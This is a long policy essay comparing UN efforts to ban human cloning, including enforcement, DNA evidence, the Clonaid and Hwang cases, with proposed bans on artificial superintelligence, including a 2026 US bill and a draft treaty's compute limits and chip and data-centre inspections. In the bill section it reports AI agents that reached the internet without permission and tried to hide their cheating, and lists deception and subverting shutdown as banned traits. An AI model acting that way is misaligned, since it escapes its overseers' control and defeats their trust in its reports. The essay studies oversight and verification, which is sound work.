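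A customary rule may still be forming. It would be tested if a government allowed a clinic to produce a cloned child. If other governments then accused that government of breaking international law, and not only of behaving badly, they would supply much of the missing evidence of *opinio juris*.

### Did the UN talks prompt national bans?

Pronto also claims that the talks partly succeeded, because they prompted governments to pass laws of their own. The dates in UNESCO's study allow a rough check. Its entries run alphabetically, and the 54 from Algeria to the United Kingdom include 46 with a datable ban that covers the whole country or territory, some of them only by implication. Sorting these by the earliest ban that each entry mentions gives the following:

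| Period | First bans | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement of Dolly | 5 | Austria, Germany, Iceland |
| February 1997 to early August 2001 | 16 | Argentina, Denmark, Israel, Japan, Peru |
| During the UN talks, to March 2005 | 19 | Belgium, Britain, Canada, Singapore, South Africa |
| After the declaration, to September 2008 | 6 | Algeria, Chile, Portugal |

New bans came at about 3.6 a year between Dolly and the French and German request, 5.3 a year during the talks and fewer than two a year afterwards. This pattern appears to support the claim, but the rate would have fallen after 2005 anyway, because most governments that wanted a ban had one by then.

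The figure for the talks is also too high, since the study often lists only a country's latest statute. It lists Norway under a law of December 2003, although Norway's delegate told the UN in 2002 that Norwegian law already banned reproductive cloning. France had forbidden research cloning before the talks began, and the European protocol already bound Greece. Without those three, the rate during the talks was about 4.5 a year, not much above the earlier one. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, even holds that national bans generally came before the cloning attempts a few groups announced in the early 2000s. UNESCO's dates suggest this is a little too strong, but he is right that many countries have never passed a ban.

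Timing alone cannot settle the question. The announcements that prompted France and Germany to write to the UN also alarmed national parliaments, so both laws and talks could have increased without either causing the other. A bill can take years to pass, and some of the laws of 2002 and 2003 were probably under way before the UN took up the subject. Tunisia's ban is dated 7 August 2001, the same day as the French and German letter, and would have looked like a response to it if it had come a month later.

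Something other than the UN prompted most of the laws whose immediate cause is known. Argentina's president banned cloning experiments on 7 March 1997, two weeks after the news about Dolly. The High Court's judgment prompted the British Act, and the gene-edited twins prompted the Chinese amendment. The United States passed no federal ban, even though its diplomats campaigned for an international ban at the UN for years.

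In Germany, national politics influenced the UN negotiations. Early in 2003 the Bundestag, the German parliament, instructed the government to change its position on the treaty. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Greens, Christian Democrats and many Social Democrats objected that a narrow treaty would seem to approve research that German law forbade.

International texts shaped some national laws, and in a few cases the wording proves it. Slovakia copied the European protocol. Cyprus has no separate cloning statute and relies on the law that ratified the protocol. The city of Buenos Aires adopted UNESCO's 1997 declaration as its guide to regulating research on the human genome. These texts all predate the UN talks, and UNESCO's study contains no comparable evidence linking a law to the talks themselves.

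Pronto's claim is therefore plausible but unproved. Four years of speeches must have reminded some governments that they had no law, and France and Germany had expressly asked them not to wait for the treaty. Proving the claim would require evidence from national debates, such as a minister telling parliament that a bill was a response to the UN. Campaigners for an AI treaty may hope that failed talks would at least lead to national laws. National bans on cloned births were easy to pass because a country lost nothing if its neighbours had no ban, but a country that alone stopped training frontier models would give up something its rivals wanted to keep.

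## How a cloning ban would have been enforced

A cloning convention would have depended on the same police, prosecutors and courts that enforce national bans. Early in the negotiations, in February 2002, the special committee suggested that the UN Secretariat collect provisions from anti-terrorism agreements as possible models, according to Motta Murguía's *La clonación humana reproductiva y terapéutica*. Many delegations wanted the convention to require states to punish violations but let each state choose its own penalties.

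### Costa Rica's draft

Costa Rica's 2003 draft convention (UN document A/58/73) took its structure from the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. In such an agreement, which lawyers call a suppression treaty, governments agree on the definition of a crime, write it into their own criminal law and help one another catch offenders. Citing the legal scholar Neil Boister, Long (2017) explains in *Bioethics, Complementarity, and Corporate Criminal Liability* that states use this method for threats they do not consider serious enough for the full international criminal law that covers genocide.

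Under the draft, a person committed the offence by intentionally creating a living organism that was genetically almost identical to a living or dead human organism. The draft named techniques only as examples, such as nuclear transfer and embryo splitting, in which a technician divides an early embryo to make artificial twins. This addressed a warning from some delegates at the February talks that a treaty describing particular procedures would go out of date with each new one. The organism's stage of development made no difference, so the crime would have been complete in the dish, days before anyone could implant the embryo, and a prosecutor would not have had to show what the scientist planned to do with it. As under the European protocol, a scientist could not have used the egg donor's mitochondrial genes as a defence.

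The financing treaty supplied the other enforcement provisions. It requires a state to have jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, on its ships and aircraft, or by its citizens anywhere. The same rule for cloning would have allowed Italy to prosecute an Italian doctor who cloned someone abroad. If a suspect was found in another member state, that state would have had to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Members of the financing treaty must also share evidence, freeze money connected with the crime and make companies liable as well as individuals. Company liability would have been useful because Long thinks corporations would probably be involved in human cloning.

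The financing treaty requires penalties that reflect the gravity of the offence but lets each country set the prison terms. Many extradition agreements cover only offences that carry at least a year in prison, so a light penalty such as Norway's three months could have made extradition harder.

Under this design, nobody from outside a country could have inspected its laboratories. The financing treaty has no inspectors. Governments report the results of prosecutions to the UN Secretary-General, and two governments that disagree about the treaty can go to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. A national health inspector or police officer could have entered a cloning laboratory, but only if domestic law allowed it and someone had given them a reason to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has an international inspectorate that visits declared chemical plants.

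Delegates had discussed stronger arrangements. According to the United Nations report of the working group's September 2002 session, the list of treaty elements that France and Germany proposed that year included "mechanisms for monitoring implementation", and one suggestion in the working group was an international cloning commission. But the commission's task would have been to follow the science and publish comparative studies. Tober (2006), who observed the negotiations for the German delegation, writes in *Towards an International Convention Against Human Reproductive Cloning* that informal talks under the Dutch delegate Bart Wijnberg in the autumn of 2003 considered a convention with sanctions, controls and a conference to review how well they worked. The United States and Costa Rica kept these ideas out of the working group's report. States did not work out who would check compliance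 because they never agreed on what to forbid.

### The same technique until implantation

Apart from its claim about implied permission, Spain's main argument against a narrow ban was about enforcement. In its 2002 memorandum, Spain wrote that a state must be able to monitor what it forbids and punish violations. It argued that reproductive and research cloning are the same process with different purposes, so only a total ban could stop someone from implanting a research embryo. Archbishop Migliore of the Holy See said the distinction between them "seems specious", according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican says no to cloning at UN assembly*. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Roberto Tovar, said lawful experiments would create the conditions for unscrupulous scientists to try to produce a cloned baby, UN News' *General Assembly legal committee resumes debate on anti-cloning text* (2004) reports.

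Tober argues more fully that if laboratories hold cloned embryos, some doctor will eventually implant one out of sympathy for an infertile patient, and the privacy of the consultation will hide it. Tober also expects lawful research to improve the method until an ordinary fertility clinic can use it. Once a pregnancy has begun, Tober argues, the only remedy is a forced abortion, which neither supporters nor opponents of abortion rights could accept. Any ban on cloned births can therefore punish a violation but has no acceptable way to reverse it. Delegates had raised the problem of an illegally implanted embryo in February 2002, but the talks produced no answer.

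France and Germany wrote in reply that a narrow treaty would be effective because it would oblige states to prohibit reproductive cloning, and that states could add preventive measures if they wished. This restated the duty without explaining how a government would detect a breach.

Austria had a better reply, although its own law banned all cloning. Its delegate, Alexander Marschik, told the committee in 2003 that a convention would add nothing if only states that already had such laws joined it. On this view, a ban works only if the countries able to clone people take part, and some of them would accept only a ban limited to reproductive cloning. For countries that permitted research cloning, another answer was to license the laboratories and police the embryos there.

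### A licensed laboratory and an unlicensed clinic

Licensed British laboratories keep records of their embryos, and inspectors can compare the records with what is in the incubators. To start a pregnancy with one of these embryos, an employee would have to take it out of the building and find a willing woman and a doctor prepared to risk ten years in prison.

An employee could easily steal a cloned embryo. Most stop growing within days, so the employee could record a healthy one as a failure and carry it out in a flask, and an inspector who read the file months later would see nothing odd. Spain and Tober are right that no regulator can follow every embryo. Keeping the theft secret would be harder, because several people would have to stay silent through a pregnancy, and probably through many failed ones, given how rarely cloning works in animals. A total ban would remove this risk by closing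 the laboratory, but its larger advantage is probably that fewer people would have practice in the technique.

An unlicensed clinic poses a different problem because it makes its own embryos. For this it needs human eggs, a microscope, fine instruments and an incubator, most of which a fertility clinic already has. A doctor willing to break a law against implanting cloned embryos is unlikely to obey one against creating them.

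The wording of the law matters more once the police find a cloned embryo. Under a total ban, the embryo is proof of a crime. If the law forbids only implantation, the doctor can say that the embryo is for research, and the police may be unable to act until it has been implanted. A licensing requirement solves this problem. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, as later amended, makes it an offence to place a cloned embryo in a woman and a separate offence to create an embryo without a licence by any means other than fertilisation. An unlicensed doctor caught with a cloned embryo would therefore already be guilty, as under a total ban. The Act also forbids commercial trading in human eggs, which is a sensible target for enforcement because Spain itself had predicted that clandestine cloning would create an illegal market in them.

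Spain's argument therefore works well against the narrow treaty of 2002, which would have let a country leave research cloning unregulated. It is much weaker against Belgium's 2003 draft, which required every party to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. But Belgium's draft did not define adequate regulation, so a government with lax licensing could have claimed to comply.

Neither treaty would have applied to a clinic in a country that had not joined. A foreign doctor who worked there might have faced prosecution when he went home, but the clinic's host country would have had no treaty duty to extradite him or hand over his records. This would have mattered if the United States had not joined, because many of its states had no cloning law.

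### What a DNA test can prove

A cloned child's DNA would be good evidence of the cloning. Forensic laboratories compare people's DNA at a dozen or more places where a short sequence repeats, because the number of repeats varies from person to person. A child normally inherits one copy of each stretch from each parent, but a clone would match the donor in both copies at every place, as an identical twin does. Ordinary twinning could not explain the match if the donor were thirty years older than the child.

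A clinic might claim that the child came from a twin embryo frozen decades earlier. Testing mitochondrial DNA could often show whether this was true. A child with the donor's nuclear genes but another woman's mitochondria is almost certainly the product of nuclear transfer. The test fails if a woman is cloned using her own egg, because then the mitochondria match too.

The hard part is getting the samples. The child's DNA alone doesn't show whether the child is a clone, so investigators need to know whom to compare it with and obtain that person's cells. They also have to collect both samples themselves, because a fraudster could send in two swabs from one person and get a perfect match. A doctor could test a fetus during pregnancy, but only if the woman agreed, and by then the embryo would already have been implanted.

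DNA evidence is therefore more useful for convicting a suspect than for finding one. This was a bigger problem for Costa Rica's treaty, which would have forbidden creating cloned embryos at all, than for a narrow one. A scientist who creates an embryo and destroys it five days later leaves no child to test, only laboratory records and perhaps some cells. Violations of the comprehensive ban would have been harder to discover, although easier to prosecute once the police had found an embryo.

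### Clonaid's baby

On 27 December 2002, Brigitte Boisselier, the chemist who ran a company called Clonaid, told reporters in Florida that a cloned girl named Eve had been born the day before. Clonaid grew out of the Raëlian movement, whose members believe that extraterrestrials created human life in a laboratory. Boisselier said Eve was a clone of her 31-year-old American mother, but she did not present the mother or the baby.

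Boisselier promised DNA tests, and Michael Guillen, a former television science journalist, agreed to organise them independently. On 6 January he suspended the project because his experts had not been given access to the family, and he said the story might be an elaborate hoax. Meanwhile, a Florida lawyer had asked a court to appoint a guardian for the baby. Boisselier said the parents were afraid of losing the baby, and she later testified that the child was in Israel. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Clonaid later announced more cloned babies but never supplied a DNA sample.

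Clonaid's claim was almost certainly false, but nobody could disprove it. Refusing a test didn't prove a hoax, because real parents might also have refused, to protect their child. The lawsuit gave Clonaid a plausible excuse for refusing, and a criminal ban would have given it a better one, because a family with a real clone would have had more reason to hide.

Investigators would do better to pursue the company offering cloning than to look for a cloned baby. A clinic has to buy equipment, obtain eggs and take payments, and a suppression treaty is fairly well suited to tracing money across borders. Regulators in the United States had already tried something similar in 2001, when Food and Drug Administration officials visited a laboratory that Boisselier had set up for Clonaid in West Virginia. She agreed not to attempt human cloning in the country for the time being. The officials could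 find the laboratory partly because Clonaid sought publicity, and a discreet clinic would have been harder to catch.

Unproved claims also affected the negotiations. France and Germany had based their "race against time" on announcements like Clonaid's. Tober mentions another from the group around the fertility doctor Severino Antinori, which said two hundred infertile couples had commissioned it to clone babies. Such announcements were easy to make, and the negotiators could not check them. They were right to take the intention to clone seriously, but the announcements were weak grounds for setting their timetable.

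### Hwang's cell lines

Hwang Woo-suk's claims were far more credible than Clonaid's. In February 2004 his team at Seoul National University reported in *Science* that it had obtained a line of stem cells from a cloned human embryo, using 242 eggs. In May 2005 it reported eleven more lines, matched to individual patients, from 185 eggs. The journal's reviewers approved both papers, but they worked from photographs and DNA charts that the team supplied.

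The exposure began in June 2005, when Ryu Young-joon, a doctor who had worked in the laboratory and co-written the first paper, wrote to *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the South Korean channel MBC. He did not believe that his former colleagues could have made eleven lines so quickly, and he feared for a boy with a spinal injury whom Hwang planned to treat. The journalists obtained cell samples and had them tested, and the results did not support Hwang's claims.

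In November MBC reported that the laboratory had used eggs from paid donors and from its own junior researchers. Much of the public took Hwang's side, and advertisers withdrew from the programme. MBC suspended the programme after news that its reporters had improperly pressured a witness. The investigation might have ended there, but in early December anonymous users of a website for Korean biologists noticed that photographs of supposedly different cell lines were duplicates. They also found suspicious similarities in the DNA charts. One of Hwang's co-authors said publicly that most of the lines did not exist, and the university began its own inquiry.

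On 10 January 2006, the university's panel concluded that Hwang had fabricated the results of both papers and had no stem cells from cloned embryos. The 2004 line did not match the DNA of its supposed donor. For the later paper, the team had produced many of the charts that appeared to show a DNA match by dividing one patient's ordinary cells between two tubes. Independent sampling is necessary to guard against this kind of fraud.

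The case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on licensing. The two papers reported using 427 eggs, but the panel found that the team had received more than 2,000 over three years. Some may not have been used in the published experiments, but nobody outside the laboratory had an accurate count. South Korea's bioethics law took effect only in January 2005, so the case was not a fair test of a mature licensing system. It does show that an inspector who relies on a laboratory's own figures for eggs and embryos may be checking one false record against another.

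Nearly two years passed between the first paper and its retraction. During that time, the UN gave up on a convention and adopted its declaration, while delegates in both camps believed that a South Korean laboratory had made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Some experts had thought that cloned embryos suitable for therapy might be only months or a few years away. Tober, writing after the fraud was exposed, called that forecast unrealistic. Knowing the truth might not have changed many votes, but it would have weakened the argument that research cloning could lead to cures.

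Ryu was right, but Hwang's supporters worked out who he was, and he lost his hospital job and struggled to find another. A ban on work hidden inside laboratories would depend on people like him, yet the financing treaty contains no protection for them. The treaty also relies on national authorities being willing to prosecute. South Korea's government had financed Hwang and treated him as a national hero, so it had little reason to look closely. His cloning research was legal, but a government might be just as reluctant to investigate a celebrated scientist whose work was illegal. An AI treaty would need to protect insiders too, because even if inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, a company's own staff would often be the first to know what it was training there.

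## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: what would be forbidden

States at the UN disagreed about how much cloning to forbid, but they all knew what a cloned child was, whereas legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define something that does not clearly exist yet. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

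### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The definition changed during those three weeks. The table compares *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued at the announcement, with the introduced bill as Stan (2026) describes it in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| | Summary, 3 September | Bill, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Banned: first test | Matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks |
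| Banned: second test | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Paused | "Advanced AI development" | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) |
| End of the pause | When a new regulator is running and has clear rules and a review process | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

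A system that passes either test would count as superintelligence, and developing or deploying it would be illegal. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains is a legal action that forces a firm to dissolve and give up its charter.

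The President's Council on Bioethics proposed a similar combination for cloning in 2002. Its members agreed on the ban but split over the temporary halt, and the pause is likely to be the more disputed half of this bill too. It would begin at once and has no end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, and one who wanted the pause to end could fill them quickly and issue lenient rules.

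American companies would also have to stop before anyone else did. The bill would require the department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the pause would take effect without one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause on those terms, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors also want to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

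ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Better than which humans?

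OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Under the 3 September wording, a system had only to match people across a broad range of tasks to fall under the ban, so Brockman would have come close to admitting that Astra did. The leading models of late 2026 equal or beat an average adult at translation, programming, mathematics and many other desk tasks.

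The introduced wording is stricter, and it is unclear whether Astra would be lawful under it. The answer depends largely on whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field, and on how the department divides cognition into domains. Astra would look superhuman on a list of a hundred university subjects, but might not on one that included running a restaurant kitchen or calming a frightened child. When Sanders announced the bill, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", a higher bar than either version of the first test. If courts read the bill that way, Astra would probably be lawful.

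The second test probably doesn't cover Astra, but nobody could check this directly. A developer would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or manipulating people. The answer also depends on a model's surroundings, because a system could carry out some plans only if it had internet access and money.

The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July gives some idea of the difficulty. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of the company's agents got onto the internet without permission and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That is alarming but a long way from disempowering humanity. A court would have to decide how much more a system must be able to do before the ban covers it.

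### A protein model and a virus model

Narrow scientific systems are easier to classify, at least at first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats any biologist at that task, but it does not work across most domains and cannot plan. Training it also took far less compute than the pause would cover. This fits Casar's assurance that the bill would not stop all AI, and his hope that the technology would bring "medical breakthroughs".

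A model that designs viruses is a harder case. It might help researchers make vaccines, and since it doesn't plan or act by itself, it would meet neither test for superintelligence. But Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design biological weapons. A virus model could easily have the last of these capacities.

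Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for. The sponsors' September documents also differed on this point. The press release listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, whereas under the summary the agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests that the rest of the system could be kept.

The strength of one of the main criticisms depends on this difference. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This criticism is a good one if having a precursor trait is enough to make a system illegal, because deceiving humans is on the list and the sponsors justified the bill with the OpenAI incident, in which the agents tried to hide their cheating.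 If the traits only trigger closer supervision, the criticism mostly fails.

### A model that passes only after modification

A company might release a model that falls just short of the first test, and someone else might then improve it enough to pass. Such improvements can come quickly. OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000.

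The 3 September summary counted a model as superintelligent if someone could "easily" modify it to meet the definition. Press accounts of the introduced bill do not mention this clause. Without it, a company could build a model that falls just short of the definition and let its customers make the final modifications.

Keeping the clause would create a different problem, because somebody would have to decide which modifications are easy. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 is a precedent, since it covered magazines that owners could "readily" convert to hold more than ten rounds. But a gunsmith can show a court how long that conversion takes, and ten rounds is a fixed threshold. An AI modification might take one laboratory a weekend and be impossible for another, and its threshold would be the same disputed standard of human performance.

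Someone might also discover the modification a year after the model's release. A lawful model would then become forbidden even though its developer had done nothing new. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone needs to run the model), nobody could recall the copies.

### No step like implantation

The scope problem resembles the one in the cloning talks. A company trying to build a better research assistant may use the same chips, data and training methods as one that ends up with superintelligence. Spain's objection to the narrow cloning ban applies fairly well here, since a law that allows the shared steps relies on people to stop before the last one.

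But cloning did have a last step, implanting the embryo, that was unusually convenient for legislators to ban. A doctor knows when he is implanting an embryo, and the resulting pregnancy is hard to hide from everyone for nine months.

AI training has no equivalent of implantation. Developers choose the data and the amount of compute, but they find out much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards, and it may have abilities that nobody was trying to produce. Public release may resemble implantation, and the bill would require federal approval for it, but a ban on release alone would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into other companies' systems, as they did during testing. The sponsors therefore had good reason to forbid development as well.

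Forbidding development makes the criminal penalties harder to justify. A doctor cannot implant a cloned embryo by accident, but an engineer might help to create a forbidden system without intending or expecting to. Courts are usually reluctant to impose long prison sentences in such cases. If prosecutors had to prove that engineers knew they were creating such a system, companies would have a reason not to test their models too closely.

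Outsiders would know even less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, points out in its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the government can't be confident it knows what capabilities companies are creating unless they have a duty to disclose.

Cloning also differs from AI in that stem cells and a cloned child are separate results, so a government could permit one and forbid the other. With AI, the same system may provide the benefit and pose the danger. A model that could run an entire drug programme without supervision would be very useful, and it might well count as superintelligence under the first test. UNESCO's working group could recommend defining cloning by its purpose, but a purpose test would do little to restrict such a model, because its developer could sincerely want only the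 drugs.

### Defining the ban by compute or by activity

A ban defined by compute avoids some of this uncertainty because developers can estimate how many operations a training run will need before they start it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme. It defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders and Casar pause. Neither figure corresponds to a known technical point at which systems become dangerous.

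The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and the university researchers who added reasoning to an existing model needed very little extra training. A fixed compute threshold will therefore go out of date. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the responsible cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule, which helps with this problem but sacrifices some of the certainty that makes a fixed number attractive.

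Legislators could instead forbid an activity. The data centre moratorium that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026 comes close to this, since it mainly targets construction, which inspectors can easily spot. But data centres also serve hospitals and banks, and companies could keep training models in the centres they already have.

A halt to using AI systems to design their own successors would target something much closer to the danger. Like implantation, this use of AI is a deliberate choice, but it is hard to define in law. Engineers already use AI models to write and test the code that trains the next ones, so a broad ban would forbid ordinary programming tools. If the law covered only fully automated research, a company could comply by having one employee approve every experiment without reading it. Outsiders also can't see the work, because it happens on the company's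 own computers.

Legislators drafting a ban on superintelligence face a choice between restricting data centre construction, which is easy to see but only loosely connected to superintelligence, and restricting automated AI research, which is closely connected to it but easy to hide. Legislators drafting cloning bans didn't face this choice, because implantation was both the decisive step and fairly conspicuous.

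### The lawyers' objection to banning an outcome

Lawyers who would have to apply a ban object that an outcome such as "able to disempower humanity" is too unclear a guide to what a company must not do. A company's lawyers would look for the most convenient reading. They could compare the model with the best human specialists, choose tests that it fails, and argue that it could not act without help. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and this bill carries a 20-year sentence. The most convincing proof that a system can disempower humanity would come only after it had done so, too late for a court to help.

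More precise wording might not work better. The 1994 assault weapons ban named particular guns and listed forbidden features, so manufacturers sold similar rifles without those features. An AI company could evade a list of banned techniques in much the same way, whereas a ban on the outcome would still apply if the company achieved it by a new method.

The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The first point is right. American drug law requires medicines to be safe and effective, which are also outcomes. But manufacturers can comply because a regulator decides whether a drug meets that standard before it goes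 on sale. A company that sells an unapproved drug has broken the law even if the drug turns out to be safe.

Yampolskiy's second point supports the same arrangement. If proof will come too late, a ban that takes effect only on proof will not work, so the government needs to control what happens earlier. The bill already provides much of that control. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. After the pause, they would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

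The sponsors could improve the bill by attaching the heaviest penalties to training an advanced system without permission. Prosecutors could prove this offence from records, and it would resemble Australia's ban on creating cloned embryos without a licence. The department would then use the definition of superintelligence to guide its decisions, and an engineer would not risk prison for misjudging what "most domains" means.

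This is probably the best answer to the lawyers, but the department would find it hard to carry out. Officials would have to judge from a plan what a model will be able to do, which its developers often can't predict themselves. They would do better to grant permission in stages and test the model during training, with the power to stop the run if an unexpected ability appeared.

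## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: how compliance would be checked

Costa Rica's draft cloning convention relied on criminal law and gave no outsider the right to enter a laboratory. The most detailed draft treaty against superintelligence would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text with commentary in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits.

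The United States and China would lead the treaty and invite other countries to join. They would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Under it, a technical body would keep registers of chips and coordinate inspections. The treaty would have no end date. Governments might lift the halt once researchers had, among other things, a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They call their numbers best guesses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on a book's website, states that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

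### The limits

The draft restricts the number of operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs permission and works under supervision.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10²³.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders and Casar pause and a hundredth of the one in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded it by training its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling. Many of their developers had published the weights, but the limit of 10²³ operations on further training would at least stop people from improving those models much.

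The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to the second test in the US bill. The treaty would presume that anyone who trained AI above the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove that a system met the definition. This answers most of the lawyers' objection to banning an outcome.

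A developer planning a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would give the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the operations needed. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

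### Counting the chips

The draft treaty measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a registered site. The threshold is based on the training limits. Running efficiently, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered laboratory could therefore do small training runs but would find it impractical to exceed the ceiling.

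New chips are the easiest to count, because very few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced processors, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of those processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and track it through testing, assembly, sale and installation at a registered site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's status complicates this, but the island already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the draft's commentary proposes something similar for chips.

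For chips already in use, officials would collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and compare them with what owners declared. Each government would submit a register of the location, type and serial number of its chips within 120 days, then update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could write off good chips as scrap.

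This half of the count is much weaker. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That leaves 900,000 chips in doubt, when 1,000 hidden chips working together could reach the ceiling in 12 days. Sales records alone would not reassure an American president that China had declared everything, also because China makes some AI chips itself. Chinese leaders would have similar doubts about the United States.

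### Finding the data centres

Governments would also search for undeclared sites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and almost all of that becomes heat. Satellites can detect the heat of a large site, along with its substations and transmission lines. Officials would compare power use with declared activity and send inspectors to suspicious sites. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

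The table combines the draft's estimates with the power that the chips alone would need.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding them | Target for registering them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
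| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Becoming difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate and register every group of more than 16 chips, but the targets in Scher and colleagues' appendix allow two years for the smallest groups. A government could miss the legal deadline while acting in good faith, and its rivals would find it hard to tell whether it was cheating.

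*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing another nuclear practice, in which inspectors check a building against its plans to look for hidden rooms. It also points out that developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. Someone could split 1,000 chips among 67 buildings, with no more than 15 in each, and connect them over the internet. The draft would treat them as one illegal cluster, but satellites wouldn't detect it. Baker and colleagues think informants and records of who has held each chip would work better against this.

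### Checking what the chips do

A registered data centre could keep running existing models for customers (inference) but could not use its chips for forbidden training. The operator would declare each job, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the site's power use, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. Cameras would show whether anyone had moved or altered the chips.

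Inspectors could also fit slow network cables, a cheap physical restriction that would let a site answer customers' questions but not train a large model. This would work because, with the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data during training than during inference. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Inspectors could use most of these tools now. The IAEA, for example, already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Engineers still have to build a secure way to monitor chips from a distance, using tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this would take another two to five years, although adding devices to existing chips might take only one or two. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that a small group of engineers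 was still working on such technology.

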